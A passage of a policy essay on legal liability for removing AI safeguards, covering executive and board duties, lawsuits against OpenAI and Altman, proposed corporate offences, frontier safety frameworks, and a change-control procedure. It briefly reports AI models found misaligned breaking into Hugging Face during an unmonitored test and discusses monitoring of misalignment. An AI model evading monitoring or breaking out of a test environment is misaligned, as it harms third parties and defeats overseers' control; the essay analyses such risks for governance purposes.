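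An officer can argue in his defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. Park said he had relied on his staff, but he already knew of a similar infestation in Philadelphia, which should have warned him that relying on them was not working.

Someone who approves the removal of a safeguard would struggle to claim they were powerless to stop it, because a person who can approve a change can usually refuse it. That defence would suit a safety engineer who objected but was overruled by the head of product. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, wants AI companies to name the people responsible for each launch and tie executives' pay to safety outcomes (*It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, 2026). Naming the people responsible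 in advance would make it harder for anyone to claim later that someone else had the authority.

The penalties can be more serious than Park's fine. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for the father and son who ran an egg producer that caused a salmonella outbreak, although neither knew the eggs were contaminated. But the doctrine applies only to certain offences, mainly under food, drug and environmental laws. Prosecutors could not use it against an AI executive unless a legislature created a suitable offence.

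### Directors who failed to look

A board of directors is supposed to find out about serious problems, even though it seldom decides whether a safety filter stays on. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it.

This duty comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million over allegations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. The judge wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. He called a claim for breach of this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win. Shareholders have to show that the directors made no real effort to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored it.

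In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders of Blue Bell Creameries sued after the company sold ice cream contaminated with listeria and three people died. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim proceed because Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was critical to the whole business. The case later settled for $60 million.

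Bad faith is hard to prove because it requires showing that directors knew they were neglecting their duty. If the story company's directors read a poor safety report every quarter and believed it, they were at most careless, and most Delaware companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. The case against them would be much stronger if they had told the safety team to stop sending reports, or had never discussed the safety of the company's only product.

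If the board itself approved removing the filter, shareholders would have to challenge a business decision rather than a failure of oversight. Delaware judges generally defer to business decisions, even foolish ones, unless the directors had a conflict of interest or knowingly broke the law. Few laws require a story-writing app to have a filter, so shareholders may struggle to show that the directors knowingly broke one. In 2023 a Delaware judge held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, usually within their own area, so shareholders could sue a head of product who ignored warnings. Any money they recovered would go to the company, not to the user who took the overdose.

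### The cases against Sam Altman

Florida sued Altman personally, alongside OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. Executives are not liable just because of their position, so the state has to connect him to particular decisions. Florida's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that he directed ChatGPT's safety policies, chose which features went into production and "personally overruled" staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. The Raine family also alleges that he overruled staff. Both complaints quote the employee's remark about the launch party, but it does not identify Altman, so the state will need emails or testimony about who refused the extra time.

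Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation of its consumer-protection law. The standard of fault is fairly low, because a violation counts as willful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, and "should have known" is ordinarily a negligence standard.

The complaint also alleges that Altman told directors at a December 2022 board meeting that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, and that when they asked for proof, they learned it had not approved some of them. If this is true, it suggests the directors were trying to oversee the company and Altman gave them inaccurate information. The board dismissed him in November 2023 for a lack of candour, and he returned within days. Altman has described himself as "an honest and trustworthy business person".

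No court has decided whether he is personally liable. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge found that she lacked jurisdiction and sent it back to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction. The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

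Uthmeier argued that Altman should join the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and that any policies should cover the whole industry (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, lists the motion as under deliberation and records no later ruling.

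Uthmeier opened Florida's separate criminal investigation in April 2026 after prosecutors read ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University. According to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026), Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT gave advice on weapons, timing and location. In a private suit over the shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned.

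The Florida Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), names only the company and its product, although Meyer describes the investigation as covering Altman. Prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies on users' threats since March 2024, the date of every change to them, and charts of its senior managers on three dates, including the day of the shooting. They could use these records to work out who was in charge when a policy changed.

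They would still have a difficult case, because their theory is that OpenAI aided the crime, and an accomplice ordinarily has to intend that the crime succeed. Uthmeier said that ChatGPT would face murder charges "if ChatGPT were a person", but its replies do not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting. In June his office said the investigation was ongoing, and it does not appear to have announced charges since.

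The Raine family and at least two people suing over the Florida State shooting have also named Altman as a defendant, and Alabama announced in August that its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in covers him as well as OpenAI (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The mother who sued Character.AI over her son's suicide also named its two founders, but the parties settled before a court decided whether the founders were liable.

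### Offences aimed at a company's precautions

A legislature can make a company criminally liable for inadequate precautions, so that prosecutors need not identify a guilty executive. Under section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act, in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Unlike the rule that attributes a senior manager's crime to the company, section 199 covers fraud by junior staff and outside agents.

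Section 199 would not cover the story company's decision, because removing a filter is not fraud. But if the company were large and a salesperson kept a contract with a group of schools by telling them that the filter was still on, that lie could be fraud. The company would then have to show what it had done to stop its sales staff from lying about safeguards.

American law has a closer parallel to safeguard removal. Banks must maintain a programme to detect money laundering, and wilfully failing to do so is a federal crime. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to commit this and other offences. Its automated monitoring had not covered about 92 percent of its transactions by value, or $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Managers had kept the compliance budget roughly flat as the bank grew. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.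 TD agreed with prosecutors and regulators to pay about $3 billion.

The offence suits a company that knowingly leaves a monitor off, because prosecutors do not have to prove that the lack of monitoring led to any particular crime. But it applies only if a law requires the monitor.

### Slabe's proposed offence for AI

In August 2026 Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and former policy adviser in Australia, proposed a version of the British offence for AI (Slabe, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, 2026). Prosecutors would have to prove two things:

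1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute. The system would not need to have known or intended anything.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Using it inside the company would count as deployment.

The company would avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent its system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

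| Offence | What prosecutors prove | How the defendant avoids conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible officer, US food and drug law | A violation, and the officer's authority to prevent or correct it | Raises evidence of powerlessness that prosecutors cannot disprove |
| UK failure to prevent fraud | Fraud by an associate, intended to benefit the organisation | Proves that its procedures were reasonable |
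| US anti-money-laundering offence | A wilful failure to maintain an adequate programme | Raises a reasonable doubt about wilfulness or adequacy |
| Slabe's AI offence | Serious harm from a system the company developed and deployed | Proves reasonable precautions and due diligence |

If the story company had trained its own model and the overdose had caused an injury above the threshold, prosecutors would have to link the app's reply to the injury. They would not need the safety team's memo or evidence of what the head of product was thinking. The company would have to prove that its remaining precautions were reasonable with the filter off. It could point to the model's trained refusals and a warning on the screen, but explaining why it thought those were enough would be very hard if its own tests had shown dangerous replies becoming 40 times as common.

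But the story company rents its model, so it would escape liability if "developed and deployed" were read literally, because it only deployed the system. The AI firm might have to defend itself instead, even though the story company switched the filter off. Changing the wording to "developed or deployed" would fix this, provided each company was responsible only for the safeguards it controlled.

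The July break-in at Hugging Face fits the proposal better, as Slabe intended, because OpenAI both trained the models and ran the test. OpenAI could explain why it had switched off refusals and classifiers, but it would have more difficulty proving that running the test without monitoring was reasonable, especially after the alert of 27 June. Its finding that the models were misaligned would not be a complete defence, because precautions are meant to contain models that misbehave.

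Slabe considers a simpler fix, Mihailis Diamantis's idea of attributing an AI system's conduct to the company that controls it. He objects that a company's safeguards would then not affect its guilt, and that prosecutors would still have to prove a state of mind, perhaps from a long pattern of harmful conduct. These are good reasons to prefer Slabe's offence, which is based on precautions, but they also explain why it cannot distinguish a malicious company from a careless one.

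### Whether the company should have to prove its care

Slabe describes his proposed offence as, in substance, negligence "with the onus of persuasion reversed". If the evidence on whether the company had been careful were evenly balanced, the jury would have to convict. He argues that this is justified because the company holds the evidence.

Courts have accepted similar rules that put a burden of proof on the defendant. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the US Supreme Court let a state require a man charged with murder to prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance. In *R v Davies* (2002), the English Court of Appeal upheld a rule that made defendants in workplace-safety cases prove they had done everything reasonably practicable, partly because they did not face prison.

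However, Slabe's own argument against strict liability also counts against the reversed burden of proof. He says that severe penalties and stigma call for proof of fault, and that convicting a careful company would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses. Under his rule, a jury could convict a company that had probably been careful if its evidence was incomplete or its experts were unpersuasive. He expects that a responsible company "would have little to worry about", but nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a frontier model.

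Official guidance would help, and a regulator could publish it for AI as the British government did for fraud procedures before section 199 took effect. Juries may still be strict. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, of failing to prevent bribery, although the company had reported the bribes itself and argued that its simple controls were adequate for its size.

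The rule in *Park* offers a compromise. A company would have to produce evidence of its precautions, including test results and its reasons for removing a safeguard, and prosecutors would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the precautions were unreasonable. This would bring the records into court without requiring the company to prove that its precautions were reasonable. Prosecutors would lose some cases in which experts disagreed, but that seems acceptable if a conviction could close a business or send someone to prison. A reversed burden is easier to defend when the only penalty is a moderate fine.

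### Deliberate and careless removals

Under Slabe's proposal, a company that never thought of a filter and a company that removed one to attract poisoners would commit the same offence. The public could not tell from the verdict which the company had done. Slabe could reply that the offence must ignore this difference if prosecutors are to be able to prove it, and that a judge can consider the company's motives when setting the fine.

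That reply holds only for fines up to the maximum for the basic offence. In *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. An American legislature that wanted much heavier penalties for intentional wrongdoing would therefore have to write a second, more serious offence, which prosecutors would have to prove to the same standard.

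The more serious offence should depend on the company's state of mind about the harm. A higher penalty for every deliberate removal would also punish the hospital poisons unit, which deliberately removed its filter but was justified in doing so. Prosecutors should have to prove that someone with authority over the safeguard acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly with respect to the harm. The statute could set a higher maximum penalty for purpose and knowledge than for recklessness.

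A higher penalty also helps deter companies. If removing a filter earns a company $20 million and the largest possible fine is $5 million, the company makes money even if prosecutors always win. A court could take away the profit under the basic offence, but a company that expects to be caught only some of the time would still profit on average. Prison for the executive who approved the removal would be harder to treat as a business cost. Slabe's proposal covers only companies, although he previously led work on Australian workplace manslaughter offences under which officers face up to 25 years in prison.

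The main objection to raising the penalty for proven intent is that it would give companies a stronger reason to avoid tests and written warnings. The basic offence would reduce that incentive, because a company that ran no tests might escape the higher penalty but would have little evidence that its precautions were reasonable.

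## What safety frameworks say about removing safeguards

A jury deciding whether a company took reasonable precautions needs a standard, and the leading AI developers have published their own in safety frameworks, which state which risks require which safeguards. Developers wrote them mainly to decide when a more capable model needs more safeguards, so the frameworks cover removing safeguards in much less detail.

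### What the developers promise

The most detailed rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, still appears to be in force, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026.

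| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the company records | Reports to the advisory group, and the group's decision and reasoning | Noteworthy changes to the safeguards described in its last Risk Report |
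| Who learns of it | The public, for major releases; employees can ask for a summary | The public, through a Risk Report every three to six months; staff and the board see fuller versions |
| Whether a rival's conduct can justify less protection | Yes, on strict conditions | Yes, with approval from the board and an independent trust |
| Whether the rules cover internal use | Yes, for some highly capable models | Yes, for internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those already reported |

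Neither policy has a procedure for switching off one safeguard on one product. OpenAI's comes closest, requiring a new review after "any significant change in the deployment conditions" that makes its earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applicable. Removing a filter that a report relied on should count as such a change. But OpenAI's examples are letting customers retrain a model, releasing its weights and adding major features. All of these give users something new, so a product team could honestly not think to apply the rule to a removed safeguard.

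OpenAI's framework also covers only extreme harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It does not cover the self-harm rules in the Raine case.

An appendix on security contains a much better rule. For its highly capable models, OpenAI requires changes to systems and applications to be "properly authorized, documented, tested, and approved before deployment". Staff must keep records and be able to reverse a change, and critical infrastructure needs approval from more than one person. The rule could cover changes to a safety filter, but the appendix is about protecting models from attackers and disloyal staff. It does not require anyone to measure how a change would affect users.

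OpenAI's framework calls for removing one safeguard, refusals, when the company tests for dangerous capabilities. These tests use a version of the model with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals", so that refusals do not distort the results. The framework does not specify what should replace the refusals during these tests, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began in one. Models at the highest level, "Critical", need safeguards throughout development. In September, OpenAI gave a model that rating for the first time, as its *Path to Astra* announced.

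Anthropic comes closer to forbidding weaker safeguards. It says the details of its protections against chemical and biological weapons may change, but that it will "maintain equally or more robust measures over time". For other safeguards, it promises only to keep to the practices in its Risk Reports "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that ongoing changes do not significantly increase risk, but this does not apply to temporary changes. If Anthropic switched off a monitor for two weeks, the public might not find out until the next Risk Report, up to six months later.

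Both companies make allowances for rivals with weaker safeguards. OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The story company therefore could not use this rule to justify matching its rival.

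Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. If Anthropic's decision to proceed relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must approve the Risk Report. These approvals are a sensible check on a company that reasons its way into lower standards. But they apply to the overall case for proceeding, and a product manager would not ordinarily write a Risk Report before loosening one filter.

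Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, also focuses on severe risks. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before Google releases a model broadly. Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Version 3.1 also requires assessment and mitigation earlier, before a model reaches a critical level (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). These requirements cover what must be in place at launch. A later removal of safeguards would go back to the governance body only if someone recognised that it undermined the safety case.

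*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve published frameworks, including Meta's and xAI's. Meta's February 2025 framework left release decisions to senior leaders and reserved its strictest response for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe. A rival's conduct could therefore affect Meta's response, because a model would not meet that condition if another company already offered the same help.

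xAI's August 2025 framework used a number, under which its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. A number makes a removal easy to check, because staff can rerun the test afterwards. It also lets a company weaken a very good filter a long way before breaking its promise. Neither framework was written with sexualised images in mind, so neither would have done much about Grok's image tool.

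### Limits that deployers cannot lift

A developer can also stop its customers from removing certain safeguards. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The model should serve what people value, and it normally treats their instructions as the clearest sign of that. It must also stay within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and remain subject to human oversight. A deployer still cannot instruct the model to cross those boundaries.

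OpenAI says it relies on values because more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. This approach may well produce better replies, but it could make some future removals of safeguards harder to detect. The Raine family could compare two versions of a rule line by line. But if a safeguard depends on how a model weighs care against faithfulness, OpenAI could weaken it through training without changing the Spec's text.

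Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements would limit a deployer who tells an agent to finish a task by any means. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to revise it to guide development from 2027.

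Like the earlier Model Spec, both documents restrain customers and models but not the company that writes the rules.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls the law "very light-touch" and says it relies on transparency. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempts those trained with less, however capable they are. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

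A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, or about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. Only the attorney general can enforce the penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

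Developers must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions and, for large developers, the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments. If a company later removes a safeguard described in the report, repeating the old description could be a misleading statement, but staying silent about the removal is harder to challenge.

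OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, while its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53's duty to follow a published framework applies most clearly to the compliance documents. A company might therefore break a promise in its voluntary policy without violating that duty, but if it claimed to have kept the promise, it could still violate the ban on misleading statements.

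New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says it will require the largest developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could expose removals that a company never announced. But if auditors only check whether a developer follows its own framework, they will reveal little about safeguards the framework omits.

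The EU code of practice is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, although the AI Act's underlying duties still apply to Meta. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. OpenAI says it will update that report if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. This could cover a major removal of safeguards. OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. Removing a filter changes what users can get from a model without changing its capabilities, so the six-month check could miss it.

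The table applies these four sets of rules to five removals. Ordinary liability law still applies to all of them.

| Removal | Duty when the company makes the change | Duty if someone is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| The story company switches off its output filter | None | None |
| A large developer loosens its chatbot's rules on suicide | Usually none | Possibly an incident report under the EU code |
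| A large developer weakens its bioweapons filter without changing its framework | Possibly an updated report under the EU code | Incident reports, if the harm is serious enough |
| A large developer rewrites its framework to permit a weaker filter | Publication, with reasons in California | The same |
| A large developer runs an internal test without monitoring | Usually none, though California requires regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | An incident report, if the event fits the definition |

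The state laws don't cover the first two removals because those laws address catastrophes. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that endangers many users separately may never meet that threshold. Another California law requires operators of companion chatbots to publish a protocol for conversations about suicide, but it does not make them justify each change.

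Even full compliance may leave a good deal of risk. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the framework "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

### A procedure for changing a safeguard

Security teams already use change control, and most of what a company needs for safeguards is in OpenAI's security appendix. A version for safeguards would have seven steps:

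1. A named person with authority over the safeguard signs the request and answers for the result.
2. That person writes down the reason for the change and any narrower option that staff proposed.
3. Testers send the same requests to the system with and without the change, and record the rates of harmful replies and needless refusals.
4. Before release, the company fixes the harm rate at which it will restore the safeguard, and checks that it can do so quickly.
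5. A reviewer who does not report to the owner or earn a bonus from the launch approves or refuses in writing. If an executive overrules the reviewer, the executive signs too.
6. In serious cases, such as weakening a protection against mass casualties or turning off monitoring of a model that can attack other computers, the company notifies a regulator beforehand.
7. The company keeps the request, the results, the decisions and the old settings for as long as an injured person could sue.

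Suppose the story company had followed this procedure. The head of product signs a request to remove the output filter, citing complaints about interrupted thrillers and the growth of a rival. An engineer proposes a narrower filter that allows poisoning scenes but still blocks specific doses. The testers try the original filter, the narrower filter and no filter.

| Version | Dangerous replies to 10,000 questions about medicines | Harmless scenes blocked, out of 1,000 |
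|---|---|---|
| Current filter | 5 | 120 |
| Narrower filter | 8 | 15 |
| No filter | 200 | 0 |

The reviewer refuses to remove the filter but approves a two-week trial of the narrower one with a tenth of the app's users. The current filter stops about 40 dangerous replies a day. The test suggests that it catches 195 of every 200, so the model must be producing about 41 a day. Without a filter, the trial group would receive about 57 dangerous replies in two weeks (41 × 14 ÷ 10). The narrower filter misses 8 in 200, so it would let through two or three of those.

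The company decides to restore the old filter if the count reaches ten. If the estimate is right, the count under the narrower filter would reach ten by chance less than once in 5,000 trials. A pharmacist checks every reply in the trial that mentions a dose.

On the ninth day the count reaches ten. Users have been giving characters their own prescriptions, which the testers had not tried, and the narrower filter often fails to catch the resulting output. The company restores the old filter that afternoon. It has no regulator to notify, but it tells the AI firm that supplies its model.

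If one of those ten replies had injured a user, her lawyers could obtain the whole file. It would prove that the company expected a few dangerous replies and went ahead. It would also show that the company rejected the far more dangerous option, had reason to think the risk was small, and stopped when the results were worse than predicted. The user might still win compensation, but she would struggle to prove recklessness. If the head of product had overruled the reviewer and removed the filter altogether, the file would instead contain the reviewer's refusal, the figure of 200 and the head of product's signature.

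Anthropic followed some of these steps when it loosened a safeguard in August 2026. It had launched its model Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless questions, consulted internal and external experts, retrained the filter and tested it. The change cut biology-related switches to the less capable model by about 85 percent. Anthropic still blocks requests it considers dual-use, such as those about virology and toxicology.

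Anthropic gave a clear reason for changing the filter and reported a measured benefit, and a filter that blocks nearly everything has plenty of room to improve. But it did not publish how often the old and new versions missed requests for harmful and dual-use research, saying only that the new filter would "still generally trigger" for them. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the new filter is "equally or more robust", as the Responsible Scaling Policy requires. Anthropic may have good reason to keep the exact figures from attackers, but it could give the figures to an outside reviewer.

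### Cost, box-ticking and weaker promises

A large developer may change its prompts, filters and models thousands of times a year. If each change needed a signed request and an independent reviewer, staff would wait weeks to fix a filter that blocked recipes. Delay can also be dangerous, because the same engineers have to repair filters that let too much through. Safety work already uses compute and delays training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

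Most changes do not need the full procedure. Software can run the tests and approve any change that does not affect the harm rate, while changes that strengthen a safeguard can take effect immediately and be reviewed later. People would then examine only the changes that noticeably raise the harm rate or switch off a whole layer of safeguards.

The automatic check must compare each version with a fixed baseline. Suppose a company instead compares each version with the previous one and automatically approves any change that raises the rate of harmful replies by no more than 5 percent. After 20 such changes, the rate could be about 2.7 times as high (1.05²⁰), although no single change looked important.

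**Box-ticking** is harder to prevent. Captain Cook College still phoned its students after removing what made the call useful, and a company could likewise keep a review that has become ineffective. The reviewer might approve every request in two minutes, or the testers might choose easy questions. An auditor can look for signs of this by checking how often reviewers refuse requests. If they have approved 400 removals and refused none, they probably aren't really reviewing them. The auditor can also check whether the company has ever restored a safeguard and whether actual harm rates matched its predictions.

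Reviewers also need enough authority to refuse. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If outsiders cannot easily tell whether a safety team exists, they will find it even harder to judge its members' independence.

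The objection with the most evidence is that companies will make weaker promises if the law punishes them for breaking their own frameworks, because cautious lawyers will write frameworks that are difficult to break. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

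Anthropic's (2026) history of its policy includes some of its own small failures. In one, it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, about a week before it first activated its stronger "ASL-3" protections, it dropped the requirement that its security standard stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It said the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not from a stolen model. Both explanations are reasonable, but the company made each change when the old rule was inconvenient.

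A much larger change followed in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 replaced this with public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and a pledge to delay in narrower circumstances. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic made the change openly and explained it, which is all a transparency law would have required.

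A company's internal procedures can't solve this, because the company can rewrite them. A law could require every large developer to log safeguard removals, whatever its framework says. It could also treat weakening a promise and then weakening the safeguard as one removal, so that the company has to justify the final result against the original protection. Vague promises would then protect a company less, though legislators would have to define "safeguard" precisely enough for companies to know what to log.

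### What outside reviewers can check

Anthropic said in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an outside organisation, reviewed part of the report. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, METR agreed as its best guess, but mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

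After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR see the examples and publish its criticism. It has since said, in an update on independent evaluators, that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". But Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only in limited circumstances, so in other cases it can stop inviting reviewers.

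METR's question was unusually difficult because nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that a model is not misaligned. It is much easier to establish whether a company removed a safeguard. A reviewer with access to configuration logs can see when a monitor was turned off, who approved it and what the tests found, and can rerun those tests on the old version. The reviewer still depends on the company for complete logs, so it should be able to pick dates at random and compare the logs with the systems. It would also need access to internal test environments, since a review limited to products on sale would have missed the safeguards that OpenAI left out in July.
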